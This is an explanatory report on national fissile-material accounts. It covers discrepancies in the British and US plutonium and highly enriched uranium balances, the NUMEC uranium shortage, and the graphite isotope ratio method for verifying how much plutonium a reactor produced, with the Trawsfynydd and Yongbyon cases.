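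The stock also barely changed, from 21.9 tonnes in 1998 to 21.86 tonnes in 2002, although submarines were consuming uranium throughout. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not fully explain this. It suggested that the ministry might count naval fuel at its original weight, including uranium that has since undergone fission.

That explanation fits poorly with the panel's breakdown of the 4.72 tonnes used. The panel attributed about 3.3 tonnes to submarines, 0.7 to weapon tests and 0.7 to research reactors. If the ministry had counted the 3.3 tonnes as used but also left them in the stock, the surplus would be more than 3 tonnes, not 0.22. The panel put the uncertainty in its submarine estimates at about 25 percent, or 0.8 tonnes, so its breakdown is also too imprecise to check the balance closely.

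Some of the surviving papers are no longer open to the public. According to Declassified UK, a news site, the Ministry of Defence began reviewing about 100,000 files on radioactive material in 2018 and had returned around 67,000 to public access by 2021. The ministry's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2021), a notice that officials were still updating in late 2025, confirms that some files remain withdrawn from the National Archives.

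### The exchange with the United States

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent plutonium to the United States under a 1958 defence agreement. In return it received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Analysts can use the exchange to compare two countries' records of the same material, which is rarely possible.

In December 1997 the DOE listed 0.5 tonnes under Barter A, 4.1 under Barter B and 0.8 under Barter C, a total of 5.4 tonnes. The British auditors' figure was 5.37, the same after rounding. This was almost a third of all the plutonium Aldermaston had ever acquired, so a serious disagreement would have undermined the British account. But the two governments had coordinated the release, and they may have reconciled their figures first. The match is good evidence that both kept track of shipments between them, but it does not test either country's production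 records.

The comparison also exposed a gap in the American plutonium account of 1996. The British account lists another 0.47 tonnes sent to the United States and 0.47 tonnes received from it, but the American account includes neither transfer. Both transfers are still classified, and each was enough for 58 bombs at 8 kilograms per bomb. The panel suggests that one country may have lent plutonium to the other. Because the two amounts are equal, leaving them out did not change the American balance, so nobody could have found the omission by checking the arithmetic.

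The American account has no matching entry for HEU because it doesn't list Britain separately, so the panel estimated Britain's share by elimination. The United States had removed 32.2 tonnes of uranium-235 from its stock through foreign transfers and classified transactions. Civil exports account for 18.6 tonnes, leaving 13.6. About half a tonne reportedly went to France for military use, so Britain probably received about 13 tonnes. If the HEU was weapon-grade, its total weight was about 14 tonnes, more than half of all the HEU Britain acquired.

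The 7.5 tonnes from the barter are part of this. The rest came after 1980, when Britain sent low-enriched uranium to the United States and received an equivalent amount of weapon-grade HEU. The Defence Secretary described the plan in Hansard (1982). The British plant at Capenhurst would enrich natural uranium to an intermediate level, and the United States would complete the enrichment. An analyst who treats this HEU as purely American therefore overlooks the British enrichment work that went into it.

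### How close the outside estimates came

The ministry published no total for plutonium production, so analysts have only a minimum to compare their estimates with. The panel calculated that minimum, 3.7 to 3.8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, by adding the weapon-grade stock, the material used in tests and the waste.

Actual production could have been higher. The 1.3 tonnes of plutonium traded in Barters A and C came from Calder Hall and Chapelcross, and some of the Barter C plutonium went into American weapons. If all 1.3 tonnes were weapon-grade, Britain had made at least 5 tonnes.

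In 2010 the panel made its own estimate of 4.0 tonnes and called it consistent with the declaration. But 3.35 tonnes of this came from Calder Hall and Chapelcross, whose operating histories were not public. The panel assumed that military production accounted for 20 percent of the heat output at Calder Hall and 10 percent at Chapelcross, choosing those shares to fit the declared stocks. Raising both shares by a quarter would add more than 0.8 tonnes. The agreement therefore shows that the declaration is physically possible, but it does not test it independently.

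The gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst made HEU from 1954 until about the end of 1961. Earlier independent estimates of its output were around 4 to 5 tonnes. Subtracting the probable American supply from Britain's declared acquisitions leaves about 12 tonnes for Capenhurst, or 10 if the American material averaged only 80 percent enrichment. The early estimates were therefore 50 to 67 percent too low.

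Analysts probably went wrong mainly by misjudging how much enrichment work the plant had done. The panel assumed that Capenhurst's capacity rose from 125,000 to 400,000 SWU a year between 1956 and 1959, and estimated 9 to 12.5 tonnes of HEU. The range reflects uncertainty about the enrichment of the product and the uranium-235 left in the tails. These two uncertainties change the result by about 40 percent, too little to explain an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two or more.

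The enlargement of the plant could explain it. Weapon-grade HEU takes about 200 SWU per kilogram if the tails contain 0.3 percent uranium-235, so 5 tonnes would take about a million SWU, or eight years of work for a plant that stayed at 125,000 SWU a year. Albright and colleagues knew that Capenhurst had grown, but analysts had few official figures for its capacity in those years and did not know how much of its work went into HEU. The American government, by contrast, had published its separative work year by year.

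## Why do the producers' own books not balance?

British auditors found more plutonium and HEU in store than their records predicted, but US stocks were smaller than the records implied, by 2.8 tonnes of plutonium in 1994 and about 3 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU in 2004. The US government has since traced some of the missing plutonium to its own plants and waste, but not the rest. Two former officials believe that Israel stole some of the uranium.

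### Where the differences come from

*Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the DOE's 1996 account, gives seven reasons for inventory differences, most of them to do with measurement. Some plutonium stays behind in tanks, pipes, drains and ventilation ducts. Operators can't weigh this "holdup" without taking the plant apart, so they estimate it. Plutonium in waste is also hard to measure, because a few grams may be spread through a drum of old piping, resin and shoe covers, and an instrument that works well on pure metal may work badly on the mixture. Spills, copying mistakes and rounding add to the differences.

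Reactor calculations can also create a gap. Suppose a computer code predicts that a batch of fuel contains 105 kilograms of plutonium, and the separation plant recovers 100. If accountants enter the prediction, the books will show five kilograms missing that may never have existed. The U.S. Department of Energy corrected some of its yearly production figures for this reason. By its count, 68 percent of the plutonium difference arose before the late 1960s, when the codes and instruments were less accurate.

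The department does not rule out theft as the cause of a small difference, and says it investigates every one. It also notes that the busiest sites had the largest differences, which suggests measurement problems. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because a busy site also offers more opportunities for theft.

The definition of "material unaccounted for" has also changed. Before 1978, it sometimes included ordinary processing losses, and officials later recalculated most of the old figures to exclude them. *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978), by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the figures for unaccounted-for material that the government published in August 1977 did not match those it had earlier given to Congress.

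### How small errors add up

When accountants add up the inventory differences of several consecutive periods, the stocks in the middle cancel, because each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. An error in one stocktake therefore cancels out once a later stocktake is correct. If workers overlook 10 kilograms in a vault, the plant records a 10-kilogram shortage that year and a 10-kilogram surplus the next year, when they find it. But an error in recorded receipts or removals stays in the total until someone corrects the record.

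These lasting errors grow more slowly when they are independent from year to year than when the same error repeats. Suppose a plant's measurements are typically wrong by 5 kilograms a year, as often too high as too low. The errors partly cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of years and reaches 5 × √25 = 25 kilograms after 25 years. If an instrument instead misses 5 kilograms of plutonium in the waste every year, nothing cancels, and after 25 years the books are off by 5 × 25 = 125 kilograms.

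A patient thief could take advantage of this. If the plant investigates only differences above 10 kilograms, someone who takes 4 kilograms a year will usually escape notice. After 25 years the thief has 100 kilograms. An accountant who adds up the whole period will see a shortage well above the 25 kilograms that independent errors would typically produce, but an instrument that misses 4 kilograms a year would produce the same shortage.

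Independent yearly errors are unlikely to explain the American plutonium difference. To add up to 2.8 tonnes over 50 years, they would typically have to be about 400 kilograms a year, or a fifth of average annual production. A persistent error of 56 kilograms a year would be enough, as would a few very large mistakes.

### The American plutonium balance

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) updates the 1996 account.

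| Tonnes of plutonium | 1994 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production reactors | 103.4 | 103.4 | 0.0 |
| Government research reactors | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Imports | 5.7 | 5.8 | +0.1 |
| Supplied by US industry | 1.7 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| **All receipts** | **111.4** | **111.7** | **+0.3** |
| Wartime use and tests | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Radioactive decay | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Fission and conversion to other elements or isotopes | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
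| Waste | 3.4 | 7.8 | +4.4 |
| Exports | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Transfers to US industry | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| **All removals** | **9.2** | **14.0** | **+4.8** |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Stock the books predict** | **102.3** | **97.8** | **−4.5** |
| **Measured stock** | **99.5** | **95.4** | **−4.1** |
| **Inventory difference** | **2.8** | **2.4** | **−0.4** |

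(The 2012 report swaps the figures for exports and transfers to US industry. The table follows the 1996 account, which itemises the exports.)

Most of the lines are easy to explain. The 3.4 tonnes for wartime use and tests cover the Nagasaki bomb and all the country's nuclear tests. Decay is mainly the loss of plutonium-241, half of which disappears every 14 years. Experimental reactors consumed some plutonium as fuel, and other reactors turned some into rarer materials such as californium. Most of the exports went to Europe and Japan for research on breeder reactors, which are designed to make more plutonium than they consume.

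Some plutonium appears in the table more than once. In 2004 the department sent plutonium oxide to France, where a factory made it into reactor fuel. The fuel then came back and went into an American power station. This one batch added to the totals for exports, imports and transfers to industry.

The stock fell by 4.1 tonnes mainly because the department discarded 4.4 tonnes as waste. The inventory difference fell because workers closing old buildings recovered about 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford. These recoveries are the best evidence that some of the missing plutonium had never left the plants. Hanford accounts for 1.1 tonnes of the remaining 2.4-tonne difference, and Rocky Flats for 0.9 tonnes.

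### The drums from Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats recorded 332 kilograms of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho for burial between 1954 and 1970. In 1995 a joint study by the two sites raised the figure to 1,101 kilograms, more than three times as much. The department attributes the change mainly to the poor instruments workers had for measuring waste containers in the 1950s and 1960s.

The early records were the least accurate. For 1954 to 1963 they show 39 kilograms, while the revised figure is 483. For 1964 to 1970 they show nearly half of the revised amount. The study also lowered some figures, such as the one for 1968, which fell from 68 to 26 kilograms.

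Rocky Flats had received this plutonium from other sites, so the national accounts already included it. If an extra 769 kilograms left the plant as waste, that amount is no longer missing. The plant's shortage would fall from about 0.9 tonnes to between 80 and 180 kilograms, a range that reflects the rounding of the 0.9, and the national difference would fall from 2.4 tonnes to about 1.6. The department describes this correction but has not applied it to the balance.

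The explanation is plausible, but the two sites estimated the revised figures decades after the burials. These estimates don't rule out that some of the 769 kilograms went somewhere else.

### Three figures for plutonium in waste

The department estimated the total plutonium in its waste at 3.9 tonnes in the 1996 account and 9.7 tonnes in the 2012 report, more than the 3.4 and 7.8 tonnes in the balance. The 3.4 tonnes include only what accountants recorded as normal operating losses, which is plutonium that operators deliberately discarded because recovering it was impossible or uneconomic.

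The estimate grew by 5.8 tonnes for several reasons, which affect the inventory difference in different ways.

| Source of the growth | Tonnes | Effect on the inventory difference |
|---|---|---|
| New discards, mostly residues once set aside for recovery | 4.4 | None: known plutonium moved from stock to waste |
| Better estimates of old Rocky Flats waste | 0.8 | Would reduce it |
| Better estimates for Hanford's waste tanks | 0.4 | Would reduce it, or raise the production figure instead |
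| A commercial landfill at Hanford, left out in 1996 | 0.1 | Little or none: most of this plutonium was not the government's |
| Other sites | 0.1 | Unclear |

About three-quarters of the growth therefore came from reclassifying residues as waste. During the cold war, operators kept residues if extracting the plutonium would cost less than making more. The government later had more plutonium than it needed, so it sent the residues to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an underground repository in New Mexico. Only about 1.2 tonnes of the growth came from better estimates of the Rocky Flats waste and the Hanford tanks.

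The Hanford tanks are harder to interpret than the Rocky Flats drums. Plutonium that went straight into Hanford's liquid waste may never have entered the production figures, so finding it now would raise both production and waste without closing the gap. A 2001 study of Hanford's records, quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, concluded that a significant amount of plutonium had gone uncounted in this way. The department still left its figure for total production at 103.4 tonnes, but acknowledged that the true amount is uncertain.

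One Hanford disposal pit shows how wrong the waste records could be. From 1955 to 1962, workers poured liquid from a plutonium recovery operation into a pit of about 10 by 20 metres. They recorded 27 kilograms of plutonium in the waste. Later soil samples indicated as much as 150 kilograms, enough that water seeping in might have set off a chain reaction. Remote-controlled machines removed 58 kilograms from the top 30 centimetres of soil, more than twice the amount recorded for the whole pit.

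Robert Alvarez, a former adviser to the energy secretary, independently estimated the plutonium in waste at 12.7 tonnes, using the department's data on individual waste sites. The panel published his estimate in 2010. Alvarez (2011), in *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, called on the department to revise its plutonium accounts. The department's own figure, published in 2012, was 9.7 tonnes. About half of the 3-tonne difference is at Hanford, where Alvarez counted some 4 tonnes and the department counted about 2.5, including waste already sent to WIPP.

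Alvarez's total is hard to reconcile with the official production figure. It is 9.3 tonnes more than the 3.4 tonnes in the 1996 balance, and reclassified residues account for at least 3.7 tonnes of the excess. Even if the waste also contained the entire inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, up to 2.8 tonnes would be left over, and the United States would have had to make that much more plutonium than it declared. The Institute for Policy Studies, the think tank where Alvarez worked, puts this extra production at 0.4 to 3 tonnes. It adds that more residues may have been reclassified at other sites, which would bring the estimate closer to the official accounts.

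### The HEU balance and the Apollo plant

According to American records, the HEU stock in September 2004 should have contained 593.3 tonnes of uranium-235, but the measured stock contained 590.5, a shortage of 2.8 tonnes. About 1 tonne of the shortage was at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, and four other plants were each short by about a third of a tonne. The Savannah River Site had 0.4 tonnes more than its records implied, perhaps because its accountants had overestimated losses. This surplus offsets shortages elsewhere, so the national total understates the errors.

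The panel thinks that underestimated waste explains most of these shortages, but that someone probably stole hundreds of kilograms from a privately owned fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran the plant and made reactor fuel there, partly from HEU that it leased from the government. The figures here come from documents that Mattson collected in *The NUMEC Affair*. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the DOE, found a shortage, which it concluded was 178 kilograms of uranium-235. It could attribute 84 kilograms to known kinds of processing loss, but not the other 94. By 1978, when HEU work at the plant ended, the total missing had reached 463 kilograms. Workers dismantling the plant recovered 95 kilograms and measured another 31 in the walls and floors. That left 337 kilograms, enough for 13 bombs at the IAEA's figure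 of 25 kilograms each.

*Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) argues that Israel took the material. Gilinsky and Mattson had both been officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing such plants. They write that NUMEC lost a larger share of its HEU than comparable firms and that its security was lax. The company regularly sent nuclear shipments to Israel, and the government did not check them. Its owners had close ties to Israeli officials, and four Israelis with intelligence connections visited the plant in 1968. A former employee later told the FBI of seeing HEU containers loaded one night in 1965 onto a truck with papers for Israel.

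The most specific evidence comes from environmental samples that the CIA reportedly took near Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. Mattson writes that they contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent. Only the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, enriched uranium to that level, and this uranium went into US naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. The HEU that the United States officially supplied to Israel was enriched to 93 percent.

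But Charles Keller, who led the government's oversight of uranium accounting at Apollo, told the FBI that NUMEC had probably lost most of the material through sloppy work. He thought that removing even 50 kilograms would have required extensive collusion. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never brought charges. The 126 kilograms found in the plant also show that much of the shortage was holdup.

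The accounts can't be used to tell whether uranium was stolen from NUMEC. Congress's auditors put the company's cumulative losses through 1966 at 1.2 percent of the uranium-235 it had received. That is not unusual compared with the national plutonium difference of 2.5 percent, although NUMEC lost 6 percent on one contract. The plant's shortage grew much more slowly after 1968, which could mean that a thief had stopped, the operators had improved or the plant was handling less HEU. Keller remarked that anyone planning to steal nuclear material would choose a badly run operation like this one.

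The case for theft therefore depends on evidence from outside the accounts, above all the samples, and the CIA has not released the laboratory results. Even if the results show Portsmouth uranium, they would not by themselves identify Apollo as the source, because other private plants also made naval fuel. Theft is a serious possibility, but the public evidence does not prove it. In 2009 the NRC declined a senator's request to clear Shapiro, writing that it could not be certain that no material had been diverted. The letter is quoted on a campaign web page titled *Senator Pressures NRC to Clear NUMEC President of Illegal Uranium Diversions*.

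### What an inspector can do with a gap

The American books were missing 2.4 tonnes of plutonium in 2009, enough for 300 bombs at 8 kilograms each, but Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, points out that it is unclear whether any of it ever existed. An overestimate of production, a batch buried in waste and a theft can all produce the same number. The figure shows that at least one entry is wrong or missing, and a breakdown by site and year helps inspectors decide where to look.

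A small discrepancy doesn't prove that the accounts are right either, because errors can cancel out and a secret plant would not appear in the books. Inspectors in South Africa had to check much more than the size of the discrepancy before they could accept the country's figures.

Göttsche warns that a state could also hide weapon material by overstating its losses. If a government kept 800 kilograms of plutonium but claimed to have found it in old waste, its inventory difference would shrink, just as the American one would if the department applied the Rocky Flats correction. Inspectors could tell a false claim from a true one only by measuring the waste, which burial can make impractical. The United States once offered to let the IAEA verify the plutonium going into WIPP, but the agency did not accept. By 2009 the repository held 4.8 tonnes of plutonium.

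## How does a reactor's graphite record the plutonium it made?

A plutonium balance starts with what the reactors made, and in the American account that figure came mostly from the government's own separation plants. For graphite reactors, a common type, inspectors could check the figure without relying on those plants. The graphite isotope ratio method (GIRM) estimates a reactor's lifetime plutonium output from how neutrons have changed trace impurities in its graphite. Scientists have tested it on a whole power reactor, and their estimate was within 0.3 percent of the operator's figure. The close match was probably partly luck, since they had calculated an error of about 5 percent.

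### Why graphite

Neutrons from a splitting uranium atom move too fast to split other atoms efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons. Many plutonium-producing reactors use graphite, a form of carbon. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, describes a stack of graphite blocks with up to 2,000 channels, each about six metres long and filled with uranium fuel. Operators replace the fuel many times but leave the graphite in place until the reactor closes. All 13 reactors that made Russia's weapon-grade plutonium were of this type, as were those at Hanford and Calder Hall.

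Some of the neutrons released in the fuel turn uranium-238 into plutonium, and others pass through the graphite. The total number that pass through each square centimetre of graphite over the reactor's life is called the neutron fluence, and it rises as the reactor makes more plutonium. If inspectors can determine the fluence at enough points, they can calculate how much plutonium formed in the fuel nearby.

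Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory next to Hanford, began developing the method in 1992. *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) explains why PNNL's scientists decided against using other parts of the reactor. Operators routinely replace control rods and coolant pipes. The shielding stays in place, but the number of neutrons reaching it varies too much from one spot to another.

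### Fetter's first version

In 1993, Fetter proposed measuring radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in a reactor's graphite or steel. A suitable isotope needed a half-life of at least 100 years, so that little of it would decay before inspectors arrived. It also had to be rare in nature and to form when slow neutrons hit a natural isotope. It could not be a noble gas, which might escape, or a substance that leaking fuel could leave behind. Only ten isotopes met all the conditions.

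Carbon-14 is an unreliable measure of neutron fluence because it forms from both the carbon and the nitrogen in graphite. About one percent of the carbon is carbon-13, which becomes carbon-14 when it absorbs a neutron. Nitrogen turns into carbon-14 so readily that eight parts per million produce as much as all the carbon-13. Hanford's graphite contained 10 to 100 parts per million of nitrogen, and the amount changes during a reactor's life, so an analyst could not tell whether a high carbon-14 reading came from a high fluence or from extra nitrogen.

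Fetter therefore preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59, which form from calcium and nickel impurities, and expected to estimate plutonium production to within about 10 percent. However, the amount of calcium-41 in a sample depends on how much calcium the graphite originally contained, which ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million in different batches of Hanford graphite. Impurity levels can even vary within a single block.

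PNNL avoided this problem by comparing two isotopes of the same element. The isotopes start in fixed natural proportions, so the analyst does not need to know how much of the element the graphite originally contained. If both isotopes are stable, their ratio also does not change after the reactor shuts down.

### From an isotope ratio to a fluence

Boron, a common impurity, is the simplest example. Natural boron is 19.9 percent boron-10 and 80.1 percent boron-11, a ratio of 0.248. Boron-10 readily absorbs slow neutrons and turns into lithium, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any. The ratio therefore falls as the fluence rises.

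Physicists express how readily an isotope absorbs neutrons as a cross section, σ, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). If N is the number of atoms of the isotope and φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second, the isotope disappears at the rate

dN/dt = −σφN

Adding up the flux over the reactor's life gives the fluence, Φ. The solution is

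N = N₀ × e^(−σΦ)

where N₀ is the number of atoms at the start. Dividing this equation for boron-10 by the one for boron-11 gives the ratio R, and rearranging gives the fluence:

R = R₀ × e^(−(σ₁₀ − σ₁₁)Φ)

Φ = ln(R₀/R) / (σ₁₀ − σ₁₁)

Metzger, Manard and colleagues, in *An Approach to Separating Pu, U, and Ti from High-Purity Graphite*, give cross sections of 3,840 barns for boron-10 and 0.005 barns for boron-11, which is small enough to ignore. For the measured ratio, the example can use a value that Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, reports from a simulation of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. Halfway up one fuel channel, the ratio had fallen from 0.248 to 0.00328, so

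Φ = ln(0.248/0.00328) / (3,840 × 10⁻²⁴) = 4.33 / (3.84 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre

At the bottom of the same channel, the ratio was 0.0507, which gives a fluence of about 4.1 × 10²⁰, a little over a third as much. Neutrons leak out at the edges of a reactor, so fewer pass through the graphite there.

These results are approximate because the value of 3,840 barns applies to neutrons at room temperature. Neutrons in a hot reactor move faster and boron-10 absorbs them less readily, so the true fluence would be somewhat higher. Analysts therefore need to know how hot the graphite was.

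### Choosing the element

Boron works well only at low fluence. In a powerful reactor like those at Hanford, the boron-10 falls below measurable levels within a few years. At a fluence of 10²² neutrons per square centimetre, about nine times the value in the example, two of every 10¹⁷ boron-10 atoms would remain, according to the equation.

Titanium changes much more slowly, because titanium-48 has a cross section of only 7.9 barns. When it absorbs a neutron, it becomes titanium-49. Natural titanium contains about 13.6 atoms of titanium-48 for each atom of titanium-49. By the same kind of calculation, the ratio falls to about 6.3 at 10²² neutrons per square centimetre. Only 8 percent of the titanium-48 has been converted by then, but this has doubled the amount of the much rarer titanium-49, so the change is easy to measure.

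de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, give a general rule for choosing a ratio:

relative error in fluence = relative error in ratio / S, where S = |dR/dΦ| × Φ/R

S measures how strongly the ratio responds to a change in fluence. For boron it is σΦ, or 4.33 in the Yongbyon example, so an error of 1 percent in the measured ratio causes an error of 0.23 percent in the fluence. For titanium, S is small at low fluence, so the same measurement error would cause a much larger error in the fluence.

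The fluence ranges in this table come from Gesh.

| Element | Main ratios | Useful fluence range | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | boron-10 to boron-11 | Low | Common in the environment, so samples are easily contaminated |
| Lithium | lithium-6 to lithium-7 | Low to intermediate | Boron-10 turns into lithium-7 |
| Titanium | titanium-48 to titanium-49 | Intermediate to high | Calcium-48 has almost the same mass as titanium-48 |
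| Uranium | uranium-235 and uranium-236, each to uranium-238 | Low to high | Uranium dust or leaking fuel can contaminate samples |
| Plutonium formed from the uranium impurity | plutonium-240, -241 and -242, each to plutonium-239 | Low to high | Same as for uranium |

Uranium is especially useful because one impurity provides several isotope ratios. Reid and colleagues tested uranium by placing ten small graphite samples in a research reactor at the University of Missouri. The graphite contained only a few parts per billion of uranium, yet the measured ratios agreed well with the calculated ones in eight of the samples. The other two had been contaminated, and the scientists traced this to the building where Hanford had stored some of the graphite, close to where people had handled uranium. Machining the surfaces had not removed the contamination.

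Inspectors can use commercial machines that go into a fuel channel and cut out a plug of graphite about one centimetre across and two centimetres long. The laboratory cleans the plug, burns away the carbon and dissolves the ash. Chemists separate the chosen element and measure the ratios of its isotopes in a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. Metzger and colleagues extracted uranium, plutonium and titanium from the same sample, so that one plug could provide several independent ratios.

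### From samples to a total

A computer model converts each ratio into an amount of plutonium. Analysts describe one fuel channel and the graphite around it, and the program calculates how the fuel and the impurities change together as the reactor runs. This produces a curve of plutonium production against the ratio. For one sample from BEPO, an early British research reactor, the boron and uranium ratios both gave about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel.

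Analysts then fit a smooth three-dimensional shape to the results to estimate production at the points they did not sample. This works well in graphite reactors because neutrons travel a long way between collisions, so the fluence changes gradually. It is highest in the middle and falls along a roughly cosine curve to about a quarter of that at the edges. *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium* (Heasler, Burr and colleagues, 2006) combines a shape predicted by a reactor model with other curves, so that the samples can correct the prediction. Adding up the fitted shape over all the fuel gives the reactor's total production.

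The samples need to come from many parts of the core. In Kang's simulation, the fuel at the centre made about 31 milligrams of plutonium per cubic centimetre, but the average across the reactor was about 16. An inspector who sampled only the centre and assumed the rest of the core was the same would overestimate the total by about a factor of two.

### The Trawsfynydd test

PNNL tested the full method between 1995 and 1997 on Unit II at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales that was about to be decommissioned (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002, *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*). The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied 90 small graphite samples from known positions next to the fuel. It also gave PNNL the reactor's design, operating conditions and fuel-loading history, but withheld its plutonium production records.

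The reactor had run at fairly high power for many years, so the scientists chose titanium. They estimated that it had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 190 kilograms. Nuclear Electric then revealed its own figure, based on records from reprocessing the fuel. Wood and colleagues report that the two figures differed by no more than 0.3 percent, or 11 kilograms.

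If PNNL's standard error was right, an estimate within 0.3 percent of the operator's figure would occur only about once in 20 tests. PNNL may have been lucky, or it may have overestimated its error. The operator's figure was also uncertain, so such a small difference doesn't mean much. The result is good evidence that the method can be accurate to within several percent, but does not show that inspectors could expect an error below one percent.

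The samples contained so little titanium that the measured ratios were biased, and the scientists had to correct for this statistically. PNNL's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that they made the estimate without knowing the operator's figure, so they could not have chosen a correction to match it.

The test was also easier than a real inspection because Nuclear Electric had no reason to give PNNL misleading information about the reactor. Wood and colleagues calculated how much this kind of information matters for a single production reactor. In the first case below, inspectors know very little about how the reactor ran. In the second, they know about as much as Wood and colleagues thought inspectors could learn about Russian reactors.

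| Source of error in the plutonium estimate | Little information (percent) | Better information (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite temperature | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Coolant and fuel temperatures | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Fuel enrichment | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Energy drawn from each fuel load | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Cross sections | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| **Combined standard error** | **6.5** | **2.6** |

Wood and colleagues also calculated that sampling all 13 Russian reactors, each with an error of 5 percent, would give a total accurate to 1.4 percent if the errors were independent. They acknowledged that the errors would not be fully independent, and their figures suggest that this would make the total considerably less accurate. Cross sections are the largest source of error in both cases, and a wrong value would shift the estimates for similar reactors in the same direction. If the same 2.4 percent error applied to every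 reactor, the total would be off by 2.4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes produced, however many reactors inspectors sampled. Using several elements would help, because each has its own cross sections.

Rademacher and Göttsche (2024), in *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology*, studied Trawsfynydd again with a method that uses several isotope ratios at once. Besides the total, they wanted to learn details such as when the reactor ran and at what power. Some isotopes can help because they decay. If two reactors reached the same fluence, for example, an isotope that decays over decades would be scarcer in the one that ran earlier.

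Rademacher and Göttsche start with many possible operating histories and estimate the isotope ratios each would produce. Full reactor simulations are too slow to run for every history, so they train a simpler statistical model on a limited number of simulations and use it to estimate the ratios for the rest. They then use Bayesian inference to give more weight to the histories whose predicted ratios better match the measurements. This produces a range of plausible histories, which inspectors could compare with the one a government has declared.

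### The proposal for Yongbyon

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is a small graphite reactor similar to those at Calder Hall. Kang proposed taking samples at 200 points in a quarter of the core and measuring their boron ratios. No samples were available, so Kang used ratios that a Korean nuclear expert had calculated with a detailed model of the reactor. From these ratios, Kang's simpler model gave an estimate of 42.84 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 42.39 from the detailed model.

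The difference of 1.1 percent shows that the simpler model loses little accuracy. But the test included no measurement errors or contaminated samples, and the model assumed that the control rods were always fully withdrawn. Real samples would give a less accurate result.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimated from public information that the reactor had made 77 kilograms of plutonium by 2020, give or take 9.9 kilograms. Graphite samples with an error of 5 percent would reduce that margin to about 4 kilograms.

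This might not be enough to settle what happened before 1994, the period of North Korea's disputed 1992 declaration. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also considered a scenario in which the country secretly unloaded and reprocessed a full core in 1989. Judging by their stock estimates, the reactor would in that case have made about 6.5 kilograms more plutonium in total. Their main estimate of production up to 1994 is only 28 kilograms. An error of 5 percent would have been 1.4 kilograms, so graphite samples taken then could have clearly revealed the difference. Each later year of operation has added to the total, so the same percentage error is now larger in kilograms and might hide the difference.

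One proposal for future monitoring is to place small metal tags in the core, which inspectors could collect at regular intervals. The tags could contain whichever isotopes give the most accurate fluence measurements. Nobody has settled on a design yet.

### Heavy-water reactors

Israel, India and Pakistan have relied more on reactors moderated by heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. These reactors have no graphite blocks to sample, so Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, proposed sampling the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water. Tubes containing the fuel run through it, so inspectors could take samples close to the fuel in many parts of the core. In reactors not built to generate electricity, the calandria is typically made of an aluminium alloy, which, like graphite, contains trace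 impurities.

Gasner and Glaser modelled NRX, a Canadian research reactor. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a copy of it. Neutron fluences in such reactors can be far higher than in graphite-moderated ones, so the boron-10 soon disappears. Titanium, chlorine, calcium and nickel are more useful than boron there, although the cross sections of some of their isotopes are poorly known.

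Inspectors would also calculate the total differently, by finding the average fluence along one fuel channel and using a model of the whole reactor to convert it into total plutonium production. In one example, an average fluence of 4 × 10²² in a channel corresponded to 264 kilograms of plutonium. Each additional channel would give another estimate of the same total. Inspectors would know something was wrong if the estimates disagreed, but an error in the reactor model could affect them all in the same way.

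When Gasner and Glaser wrote, nobody had tested this method on a real reactor. It also requires the original calandria. NRX had a partial meltdown in 1952, and if operators replace a damaged vessel, samples from the new one will show only what happened after the replacement.

### What the method can't establish

The fluence shows how many neutrons a reactor produced, but not how many of them made tritium instead of plutonium, as some did at Savannah River. Fetter considered it virtually impossible to distinguish tritium production from plutonium production using the fluence alone. Inspectors could only check whether the declared amounts of both were consistent with the fluence. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt note that later research has looked for other isotopic evidence of tritium production.

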